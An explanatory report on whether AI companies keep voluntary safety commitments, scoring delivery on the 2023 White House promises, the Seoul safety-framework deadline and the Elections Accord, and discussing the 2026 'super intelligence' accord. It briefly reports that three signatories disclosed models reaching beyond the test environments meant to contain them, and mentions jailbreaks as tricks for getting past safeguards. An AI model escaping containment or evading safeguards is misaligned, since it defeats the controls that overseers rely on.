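# Whether voluntary industry safety commitments with milestones are kept

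## What counts as keeping a voluntary commitment

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by companies that no law or contract obliges them to make or keep. Chemical firms, carmakers, cocoa traders, and food and clothing companies have made such promises, as have many firms about their carbon emissions and, since 2023, the developers of large AI models. Governments often broker them. A promise usually takes less time than a statute, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, add that companies can try different ways of reaching the same goal and that one set of promises can span countries with very different legal systems. But a company that does not deliver faces no penalty under the arrangement itself. Evidence is needed to establish how often companies deliver anyway, whether they do so on time, and whether they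 would have acted the same way without a promise.

Companies often make commitments jointly through a scheme, which is a set of shared commitments and any reporting rules that go with them. A company that joins a scheme is a signatory. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House on product safety, security and public trust, and nine more companies signed over the following year. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, technology companies launched the AI Elections Accord, pledging to take "reasonable precautions" against AI tools that disrupt elections (PBS News, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, 2024). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework (a policy on how a company will measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models) by the next summit, in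 France. On 29 September 2026 leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's new name for AI). They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee.

The 2026 accord makes it somewhat more urgent to know whether companies keep voluntary safety commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that three of the six signatories had disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond the test environments meant to contain them. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies and the White House added deadlines on 3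 December. These are 31 December 2026 for an internal team and an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. The record of earlier commitments can help show how far such deadlines can be relied on.

### Dates, checks and causes

A milestone is a stated action or result due by a stated date. Many commitments contain none. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the official text of the 2023 promises, describes them as commitments that the companies "are making immediately". This wording is harder to break than a deadline, though it sounds stricter, because it gives no date after which an outsider can call the action overdue. The verb also matters. In December 2026 the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month, so a company without one on 1 January has missed a milestone. On board oversight, the White House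 said only that the companies "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by 31 January, so a company whose committee has not met by 1 February can answer that it aimed to.

Verification means that someone the company does not control checks its claim. A company's own progress report is still a claim, even after an outsider scores it. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had published, and acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without publishing anything about it. An external audit comes closer to verification, but how close depends on who picks, pays and can dismiss the auditor, and on whether anyone outside the company sees the findings.

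Additionality is the part of what companies did that they would not have done without the scheme. A company that promises to do what it already does, and keeps doing it, has kept its commitment without adding anything. Wang and colleagues found that every company in the White House scheme reported what its models can do, which they note the market rewards anyway. They recommend that signatories publish a report, for example six months after signing, partly so that readers can see whether a company changed its conduct or only described what it was already doing.

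Companies may free ride on a voluntary scheme, gaining reputation or protection from it without doing what it requires. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the impression of significant action where a company has changed nothing. Part of the protection is against regulatory threat, the prospect that lawmakers will impose rules if the voluntary scheme fails. The 2023 signatories said that they intended to follow their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The 2026 accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, but such a mild remark can put pressure only on companies that believe lawmakers would act on it.

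"Voluntary" describes how a commitment is made, and breaking one may still have legal consequences. The law firm Arnold & Porter cautions signatories in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that regulators or private parties might treat a broken commitment as a deceptive practice.

### One invented scheme, three success rates

Someone who asks whether a scheme worked may want to know whether the companies acted by the deadline, whether they did everything they had promised, or whether the scheme caused them to do it.

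Suppose 20 companies join a scheme and each promises to publish a plan by 1 June and then carry it out. Fourteen publish on time, and ten of those carry out their plans in full. Four of the ten would have done so anyway, perhaps because a large customer had already demanded it. The scheme's success rate is 70% if success means publishing on time (14 of 20), 50% if it means carrying out the plan in full (10 of 20), and 30% if it means carrying out the plan in full because of the scheme (6 of 20). All three figures are correct, so a trade association and its critics could cite different rates for the same scheme.

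The 70% and the 50% are delivery rates, meaning the share of signatories, or of promised items, that met the milestone. A delivery rate depends on its denominator. If someone counts full performance among only the fourteen companies that published, and leaves out the six that did not, 50% becomes 71%. Real schemes raise the same difficulty. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the Seoul text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), that names 16 companies. The British government had added further organisations to its own list by 7 February 2025, the month of the French summit, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the total as 20. If, hypothetically, eight companies had published a framework in time, the delivery rate would be 50% on the shorter list and 40% on the longer one. It is also debatable whether a company that joined shortly before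 a deadline should be counted at all.

Some signatories make promises that require nothing of them. One of the 2023 promises to the White House concerned ways of marking AI-generated audio and images. Half of the 16 companies made no models that produce either, and Wang and colleagues credited them with keeping the promise. A stricter scorer would exclude such companies when calculating the share that kept it, so readers need to know which method the scorer used.

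Nobody can observe the 30% directly, because nobody can see what the ten diligent companies would have done if the scheme had never existed. Researchers usually use a group of similar companies that did not sign as a stand-in for that world. Suppose there are 20 of these, and four take the same measures without having promised to. Subtracting their 20% from the signatories' 50% gives 30 percentage points, which is the right answer in this invented case.

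The 30-point estimate is right only because signatories and non-signatories were alike to begin with. If the companies that joined were already more willing to act, perhaps only two of the 20 non-signatories would take the measures, and the scheme would appear to have raised performance by 40 points when it had raised it by 30. Non-signatories may also copy signatories. If six of them take the measures, two of the six only because signatories made them standard practice, the estimate drops to 20 points and leaves out the scheme's effect on companies that never joined. The result also depends on when it is measured. A company that would have acted a year later without the scheme counts as additional on the due date, but not a year later.

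Which of the three rates matters depends on the reader's purpose. Full performance is the relevant rate for judging whether a company can be trusted, and the four companies that would have acted anyway should not be marked down for that. The 30% is more useful to a legislator choosing between a voluntary scheme and a statute, who would also want the corresponding figure for the statute.

### Late, partial, rewritten, unreported

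Slippage is the gap between what companies promised and what they had done by the due date. It takes four forms, and a study designed to detect one can easily miss the others.

Late performance is the simplest case. At the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a late April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had yet to give the British government's AI Safety Institute that access. A single check cannot distinguish a company that is late from one that will never deliver. That takes a second check some months later, which few people make once the summit is over.

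To judge whether a company has partly kept a commitment, a scorer has to decide what keeping all of it would involve. In 2023 the companies promised the White House to protect their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights would have the model. The promise covered cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company that limits access but has no insider programme has kept part of it. To handle such cases, Wang and colleagues split the companies' eight promises into 30 items, each of which a company either satisfied or did not. Splitting does not help when the wording is vague. The companies also agreed to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and no one can say when a team has been given all the power it was promised. The scorer has to decide what counts as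 partly or fully keeping a promise like that, and the fairest thing a scorer can do is publish the criteria.

A company can also change the promise and keep the new one. The Seoul signatories allowed for this by saying that their approaches "may evolve", provided that they publicly explain the changes and their reasons. They also made a pause pledge, promising not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and others where appropriate. If a company raised a threshold a week before its new model would have crossed it, it might not violate the pledge as written, and a reader who saw only its current policy would not notice the change. Slippage therefore has to be measured against the text as it stood when the company signed.

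Rewriting a commitment can strengthen it. The first version of the White House commitments, in July 2023, covered models more powerful than any then on the market. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each new signatory's own best model. The July wording would have covered almost nothing from a company some way behind the leaders.

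The remaining form is silence, where the date passes and nobody outside can tell what happened. Of the eight promises made in 2023, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies sometimes have good reason to keep quiet, since a detailed account of how a firm guards its model weights could help someone steal them, and the Seoul text exempts information whose release would increase risk. Wang and colleagues enter a zero where they find no public evidence, which gives companies a reason to publish but will sometimes mark down a company that kept its promise. In the invented scheme, if two of the ten companies that carried out their plans had told nobody, this rule would yield 40% instead of 50%. Leaving silent companies out of the count has the opposite fault, because it rewards companies that hide a broken promise.

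A company that falsely announces it has delivered falls into none of these four categories and counts as a success until somebody checks the claim.

### Kinds of evidence

No single method detects all four forms of slippage and also measures additionality. Researchers have scored companies' disclosures, counted the documents published by a deadline, compared old policies with new ones, compared scheme members with non-members, tracked targets to their due dates, written histories of particular agreements, and run experiments in which people make and break pledges. Theory and law help explain the results but don't give a delivery rate.

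| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scores based on company disclosures | How much companies say they have done | Silence looks like failure, and nobody checks the claims |
| Counts on the due date | Which companies published on time | A punctual document may be thin, or the company may ignore it |
| Comparison of successive policies | What a company removed, added or softened | Wording is not conduct |
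| Comparison of members with non-members | Whether the scheme changed behaviour | Companies that join may differ from the start |
| Dated targets followed to the end | Whether the result arrived in time | Other causes may explain the result, and companies drop or redefine targets on the way |
| Case histories | How a particular promise held or slipped | Writers tend to choose striking cases |
| Laboratory experiments | Whether a pledge, a review or a deadline alters choices | Volunteers playing for small sums are not companies |

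## Scoring AI companies on what they disclose

The 2023 White House commitments set no due dates and mostly require no reporting, so outsiders who want to measure how often companies keep them have to rely on what the companies chose to make public. Wang and colleagues published every score with a reason for it, so readers can check how each average was reached, and some averages are better supported than others.

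### Eight promises, thirty items

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the commitments as immediate steps while the administration "moves urgently on regulatory action".

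The companies agreed to red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find flaws, and to share information about dangers with one another and with governments. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The last two promises were less specific. The companies would research societal risks, and they would apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change while helping students, workers and citizens to understand it.

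Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 items from the official text and wrote criteria for each. Some of the criteria are narrow. To get credit for limiting staff access to model weights, a company had to show that it restricts the weights themselves. Cohere had written that only authorised employees can reach its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools, and it scored zero on this item.

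They gathered blog posts, technical reports, safety policies and the documents that developers release with their models, then used an AI search tool to look for evidence on each item for each company and read the results. They accepted only what a company had published itself by 31 December 2024, and excluded press reports, leaks and outside analyses so that companies would control their own scores. For items about a particular model, they judged the company's flagship, which was o1 for OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic and Llama 3.3 for Meta.

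Two of the four authors separately scored all 480 company-item pairs. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and all four settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement. Two people who each answered yes at random about half the time would match on about half the items, so 75.6% is roughly midway between guesswork and full agreement. Vague promises and uneven detail in the companies' documents caused much of the disagreement.

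### What the companies scored

Companies satisfied 53.3% of the items on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 of 30), followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3% (4 of 30), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Items | Average score | Companies credited on the easiest item | Companies credited on the hardest item |
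|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 8 used outside testers | 2 covered every risk listed |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 16 joined a forum | 2 shared non-public information with government |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 23% | 5 secured the weights | 2 had an insider-threat programme |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% | 7 added AI to an existing scheme | 4 set up a new one |
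| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% | 15 marked images | 14 marked audio |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 16 reported capabilities | 5 reported tests for severe risks |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 12 did safety research | 2 empowered a trust and safety team |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 9 supported research on them | None helped citizens understand AI |

Scores differ sharply by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its six members averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Membership itself earned points, because Wang and colleagues counted it as evidence of sharing information with other companies and of belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. But without those two items,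 the members would still lead by about 30 percentage points, down from 34.

Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher, averaging 69.0% against 44.6% for the September group. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish something before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues doubt that time is the main reason and suggest that the commitments suited the first group's business better. This is hard to treat as a separate finding, though, because the July group consists of the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the September average, so signing early does not seem to have helped it much.

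### Points by default

The 92% for marking AI-made content is the highest score in the study, but eight companies received all four points because they had nothing to mark: Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI. The other eight averaged about 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Apple, one of these eight, scored zero because it had announced that it would label AI-made images but had not shown that it did.

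The points awarded by default distort the overall scores more than the scores for this one commitment. Four points out of 30 add 13 percentage points to the score of every company that received them. Palantir also got full marks for model-weight security because, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, it did not develop frontier models and so had no such weights to protect. Half of its 14 points came by default, giving it a published score of 47%, but it satisfied only seven of the 23 items that applied to it, or 30%.

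The scoring of Palantir also accounts for the two averages Wang and colleagues give for model-weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body of the version that appeared in conference proceedings in October 2025. With Palantir's three points, the companies have 11 of 48 possible points, or 22.9%. If Palantir scores zero, they have 8, or 17%. Because Palantir had nothing to protect, it would be better to leave it out, which gives 8 of 45, or about 18%. The 17% figure is therefore the better guide to how the other fifteen did. The overall average also varies between versions, from 52% to 53.3%. The overall and group averages above come from the body of the proceedings version because they match the published grid of scores, where the companies have 256 of 480 points.

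Removing all 36 default points, including one that Amazon received for having no audio model, leaves 220 of 444 points, just under 50%. The Forum members' score barely changes, at 74%, while the other ten companies' score falls from 40.7% to 34%. The published averages therefore mainly inflate the scores of the companies least involved in building large models, and they understate the gap between the two groups.

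The scoring is too harsh in at least one place. Under the White House text, a company can either set up a new bounty, contest or prize for people who report weaknesses in its AI systems or add those systems to an existing bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws). Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate items, so a company that did only one kept the promise as written but scored 50%. Eight of the 16 companies did at least one, so half kept the promise, not 34%.

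The scorers also made some slips, as one would expect with 480 judgements. They gave Amazon zero for external red-teaming because they found no relevant evidence, but further down its sheet they note that Amazon reported using external red-teamers without giving the results.

### Credit for weak performance

A company can also score well on a promise that it is keeping badly. Wang and colleagues credited companies for steps towards a commitment even where their other conduct worked against it. Meta got the point on protecting children for partnering with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

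Transformer published *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* a year after the first signing. In it, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses developers for the website AI Lab Watch, said that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. The bug bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards. These programmes arguably still complied because the promise was so loosely worded.

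He also said that OpenAI's bounty excluded all problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both bounty points, including one for expanding the programme to cover model issues, and cited the company's 2023 announcement. One of the two accounts is wrong, unless OpenAI widened the programme in the second half of 2024 and the cited document is unrelated to that change. Scorers who can use only company documents have no way to find out which.

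The same rule excludes evidence about how well a company did what it described. The study gives OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, based on the document OpenAI published about its o1 model. Transformer recounts a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o, an earlier model, into a single week, with a whistleblower recalling that "we basically failed at the process". Both accounts may be accurate, since they concern different models. But the rule would have excluded the whistleblower's account even if Wang and colleagues had been scoring GPT-4o.

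### Asking the companies directly

Instead of searching for documents, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, used answers that signatories of the AI Elections Accord gave when somebody asked. The accord has 27 signatories and eight commitments. They cover tools to prevent or identify deceptive AI-made election content, assessing models for election risks, detecting such content on platforms and responding to it, working with other companies, publishing policies, consulting outside experts and educating voters. According to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), companies had three chances to report in the year after signing:

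- Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to signatories in May 2024 and asked what they had done.
- The accord's own website published progress updates in September 2024.
- The Brennan Center asked all 27 companies for further information in December 2024.

Twenty-three of the 27 companies (85%) answered Senator Warner. Fewer than half used the accord's website, and only 12 replied to the Center. Six companies answered every time: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Companies may be more willing to account for their promises when a senator asks, but Warner also asked first, and a company with nothing new to add had less reason to write again. Google referred the Center to the update already on the accord's website, and ElevenLabs sent a link to an earlier statement.

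On average, companies addressed 66.4% of the eight commitments across the three opportunities, and 75% in their replies to Warner. The 66.4% average excludes at least some of the cases where a company did not respond. If the Brennan Center had counted every missed opportunity as zero, the average would have been below 60% even if every reply had covered all eight commitments, because two of the three opportunities drew replies from so few companies.

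A company could address a commitment while reporting little. X, the social media platform, told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform", but it described no mechanism. The Center rated whether each claim showed that the commitment was met, partly met, or unreported, then kept a company's best rating from the three rounds. Every signatory had a substantial share of partial ratings. The Center marked commitments that made no sense for a company, such as content rules for the chip designer Arm, as not applicable instead of awarding a point, which avoids the problem with Wang and colleagues' watermarking score.

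The reviewers did not check any of the companies' claims, so a rating of "met" means only that a company described in some detail what it says it did. The accord gave outsiders no right to audit the companies and set no common measures of progress. The Center also notes that there is no direct evidence that AI-made disinformation changed the outcome of a major election in 2024, but this does not show whether the companies kept their word or whether their work made any difference.

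### Silence and secrecy

Companies can fairly reply to much of this that silence is not a breach where they never promised to publish. A score of zero may also mean only that the scorers missed a document. The case for silence is stronger still on security, because disclosure could show thieves which developers have no programme for catching disloyal staff.

Some companies probably scored zero for work they actually do. IBM and Nvidia both sell services for detecting insider threats, but both scored zero on that item because neither clearly stated that it uses such protection for its own models. It would be odd, though not impossible, for them to sell it without using it themselves. Asking a company directly can also turn up information that a search of its website doesn't. Amazon told the Brennan Center, in an email the Center published, that it had worked with others to develop red-teaming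 methods for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others (Schrantz, 2025).

But this defence covers only part of the record. Only 30% of the 224 zeros in the published grid concern model-weight security (37) or information sharing (30), the two commitments where there is most reason for discretion. Another 40 concern public reporting, where a company breaks its promise if it publishes nothing about a model the promise covers. Keeping rewards for reporting flaws secret makes no sense, since people can't apply to a programme they have never heard of. Secrecy also does little to explain why none of the 16 companies showed that it had helped citizens to understand AI.

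Even on security, a company can usually confirm that a safeguard exists without describing how it works. Anthropic indicated that it had an insider-risk programme, and OpenAI described a service that controls access to its model weights. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the three security items, and infer that the others could disclose more with little downside. They may be slightly too optimistic, because once most companies confirm that they have a safeguard, a thief could infer that those who stay silent lack it. An auditor who sees the confidential material and publishes only a verdict would avoid most of that problem. The Brennan Center recommends that signatories of any future elections accord pay into a common fund for independent audits.

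A company's silence is also more informative when it has been asked directly. The Center's request covered the White House commitments as well as the elections accord, and Google answered the White House list one commitment at a time. On protecting model weights, it wrote that its models sit in its own infrastructure, "where we can apply our Secure AI Framework". It described its security teams and an industry coalition but did not mention an insider-threat programme, which the commitment calls for by name. Schrantz wrote mostly about how Amazon protects its customers' data. Neither answer proves that anything is missing, but both companies could have given a plain yes and did not.

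The scores on the eight commitments therefore do not all measure the same thing. The 64% for public reporting comes closest to a true delivery rate, because publishing the document is what the companies promised to do. Even that figure depends on strict criteria. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had all published safety evaluations of their flagship models, but they scored zero on that item because they left out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, though the White House text allowed companies to withhold results that it would be irresponsible to disclose. The figure for model-weight security, whether 17% or 23%, shows how seldom companies had said anything specific about it in public, and is weak evidence of how well they guard their models.

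### No starting point

Neither exercise measures what companies were doing before they signed, so neither can show whether the commitments led them to do more. Wang and colleagues told their search tool to look for activity since the beginning of 2023, half a year before the first signing, but some of the evidence they accepted is older. Salesforce's point for protecting children relies on an initiative from 2019. Meta has two points for work it announced in 2022, a partnership on climate change and a free course on deep learning. All this work may have been worthwhile and may have continued in 2024, but a promise made in 2023 did not cause it to begin.

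It would be more informative to score documents from June 2023 on the same 30 items and compare the two sets of scores. Even then, a rise in scores might reflect a general trend toward publishing more, including among developers who had promised nothing. Mistral AI and xAI could serve as a rough comparison because they signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 but not the White House ones, although the Seoul commitments would make any difference after that date harder to interpret.

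The closest thing to a second measurement is an earlier survey by Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review. For the first anniversary of the commitments, in July 2024, she asked the seven original signatories how they had kept each promise, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues report that she found evidence of technical work such as red-teaming and watermarking, and less on information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting. They say their findings largely agree with hers, but the two differ on public reporting, where the same seven companies score about 76% in their grid, compared with 57% on red-teaming. The difference may be due to method, since she relied on brief replies and they had hundreds of documents.

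Nobody appears to have repeated the scoring since, although Wang and colleagues released their search scripts and sources for others to reuse. Outside groups have graded the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul, and the AI Safety Index grades companies on safety more generally, but they use different measures. The scores therefore describe companies at the end of 2024, three weeks before the administration that had brokered the promises left office. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop at the time that federal pressure on AI companies to act in the public interest would weaken under Donald Trump. A single set of scores from December 2024 cannot show whether she was right.

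A new round of scoring would need a public text to score against, and the 2026 accord has one that includes dates. Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration met several companies in August 2026 to review a draft of another voluntary scheme, for vetting the most capable models before release. The administration reportedly had no plans to share it beyond a select group of companies.

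## Checking AI companies against a summit deadline

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check than the White House promises because the companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

### What the companies owed

A signatory could publish its framework by the deadline and still fall short, because the commitments also covered what the framework should contain. Under the text held by AGORA, each company would set thresholds at which severe risks from its models would be intolerable unless it reduced them. It would explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk, and set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold. It would also explain what part, if any, governments, academics or the public played in assessing its risks and checking that it followed its framework. The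 text adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

The signatories also affirmed a list of good practices that largely repeats the 2023 White House promises. They attached no date to these.

Some companies had much more to do by the deadline than others. The UK government announced that companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already", and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had. Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined only on Friday 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025). The summit began the following Monday, so any of these four without a framework had only the weekend to write one.

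### Who published

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, keeps the most useful list of published frameworks. It introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and offers to help companies write them, so it has some stake in their spread, but counting documents leaves little room for bias. The March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with a published framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The December 2025 edition lists the same twelve. They make up 60% of the 20 signatories, and include ten of the 16 original signatories (62.5%) and two of the four that joined later, Magic and Nvidia.

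METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list on its website, covers the other eight. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for on-device AI, which runs on phones and other gadgets instead of in data centres.

It is harder to establish how many companies met the deadline itself, because METR's report lists the frameworks without saying when each appeared. An earlier version of METR's running list, from after xAI had released a draft but before Nvidia had published, has eleven companies. Excluding xAI's draft leaves ten, Magic and nine of the original signatories. All ten seem to have published in time, though some only just. Cohere's file name includes "february-2025", and Amazon's ends in "final-2-9", presumably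 9 February, the day before the summit. This is reasonable evidence but not proof, since the list could date from late February.

The delivery rate moves a good deal with the definition:

| What counts as delivery | Original 16 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Final framework by the Paris summit (probable) | 9 (56%) | 10 (50%) |
| Final framework by March 2025 | 9 (56%) | 11 (55%) |
| Final or draft framework by March 2025 | 10 (63%) | 12 (60%) |
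| Final framework by December 2025 | 10 (63%) | 12 (60%) |
| The same, plus IBM's and Samsung's documents | 12 (75%) | 14 (70%) |
| Framework with capability thresholds, December 2025 | 8 (50%) | 9 (45%) |
| Framework with conditions for halting both development and deployment, December 2025 | 6 (38%) | 6 (30%) |

The 75% figure is too high. The companies promised a framework "focused on severe risks", and METR describes IBM's document as something less than that. Samsung has a better excuse, because the Seoul commitments apply to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and a company that makes only small models for its own devices could argue that they didn't cover it. But Samsung still chose to sign them.

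The last two rows come from METR's December tally of what each framework contains, and they may be too strict. METR found no capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that trigger new safeguards) in the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, but the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by where they deploy a model. The pause pledge covers both development and deployment, but METR found conditions for halting both in only six frameworks, those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that four of those six companies have since weakened their pause pledges. The tally also depends partly on judgement. METR credited Nvidia with conditions for halting development in December but not in March, although its running list shows no revision of Nvidia's framework.

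Few companies seem to have caught up since. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework by 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, according to evidence collected by the Future of Life Institute. Mistral may have an unpublished one, because it has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give a framework to the EU's AI Office, but at Seoul it promised to publish its framework.

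### Did the promise add anything?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, so they provide little evidence about the deadline's effect. Of the other 13 original signatories, seven (54%) had published a final framework by December 2025. This is a better estimate of how often the promise was followed by something new, but it doesn't show how many frameworks the promise caused. Some of the seven would probably have written one anyway, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues, whose scoring of the frameworks comes below, point out that EU and Californian rules now refer to such documents.

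The Future of Life Institute's index of nine companies allows only a limited comparison, because just two of them had not signed the Seoul commitments. Five of the seven signatories had published safety frameworks, while the two non-signatories, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, had not. Signing may not explain the difference, because both non-signatories are Chinese and Chinese signatories had not published either. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. The same article describes a risk management framework from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory that was not a Seoul signatory.

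### xAI's two deadlines

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, missed two dates with the same document. It released a draft in February 2025. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, places the release at the summit, which he wrongly calls the Seoul summit. The copy that METR links to has 20 February in its file name, ten days after the Paris summit opened. If Çelebi is right about the timing, xAI had something to show on the due date, but not much. The draft described benchmarks that the company "could" use to measure its models. Çelebi notes that it applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development", and that xAI did not explain how it would identify and carry out measures to reduce risk.

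xAI set itself a deadline of 10 May 2025 for the final version. The date passed with nothing published, which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out. The final framework has a file name dated 20 August 2025. If xAI published it that day, it came 102 days after the company's own deadline and more than six months after the one it had accepted at Seoul.

In METR's tally, the final version gained conditions for halting deployment and some accountability measures, but lost credit for stating when xAI would evaluate its models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised xAI for setting quantitative thresholds, but found that the framework covered few risks and did not specify what measures would follow when a model crossed a threshold. In July 2026 the institute was harsher, writing that no procedure connected crossed thresholds to decisions about deployment. METR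 and the institute appear to disagree about whether xAI has committed itself to halting deployment, probably because METR records whether a framework contains conditions for doing so, while the institute's reviewers ask whether those conditions would bind the company. xAI's wording supports the institute's view, since the framework outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

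The second deadline was at least useful to outsiders, because without it xAI could have left its draft in place indefinitely.

### What the frameworks contain

The Midas Project, which campaigns against corner-cutting by AI companies, graded the original signatories within days of the summit. Its press release of 19 February 2025 reported that ten of the 16 had failed to fulfil every component of the commitment in public (The Midas Project, 2025). One would expect a campaign group to choose an unflattering figure. Anthropic had the best grade, a B-, and six companies had an F. The grades express the group's opinion of the policies as written and, where it had evidence, as carried out.

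METR's list also shows six original signatories without a framework. If these are the companies that received an F, then the other four of the ten, including xAI and Meta, had published something that lacked a required part. The remaining six of the 16 companies (38%) had delivered everything in some form. METR's count of frameworks with both halting conditions gives the same percentage, but for a different set of companies, because it includes Meta. The Midas Project called the risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies, including the six that passed, and named OpenAI and Microsoft.

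Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) made a much more detailed assessment in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scoring the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, keeps them within limits and organises the people responsible. For each of the 780 scores, they give a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can identify exactly which judgements it disputes.

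The researchers work for SaferAI, an organisation that advocates stricter risk management in AI. They took their standard from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, one of the six researchers. They are therefore measuring companies against their own idea of a good framework, which is defensible but which the companies did not agree to.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the highest score among the twelve on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median. At least one company has already written down each of the practices behind that score, so another company could reach it mostly by copying them.

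The gap is widest in governance, where a company that copied the best of its peers would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Only Anthropic documented something like an executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Other industries have had such roles for decades, so the twelve could also copy them from outside AI. The gap is narrowest in analysing and evaluating risk, at 39% against 17%, partly because nobody has yet worked out how to do this well for AI.

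The 54% is probably somewhat too high. Scoring involves judgement, so taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion will tend to select overly generous ones. Some practices may also be hard to combine, or may suit a large company but not a small one. These problems are unlikely to account for a threefold difference.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment appeared in a framework, not how good it was or whether the company acted on it. They also say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The 18% is therefore not the share of promises kept, and a company could score 34% while ignoring its own policy. A company could also score 10% and have kept its word, because the Seoul signatories did not promise to appoint a risk officer or to meet the standards of nuclear power.

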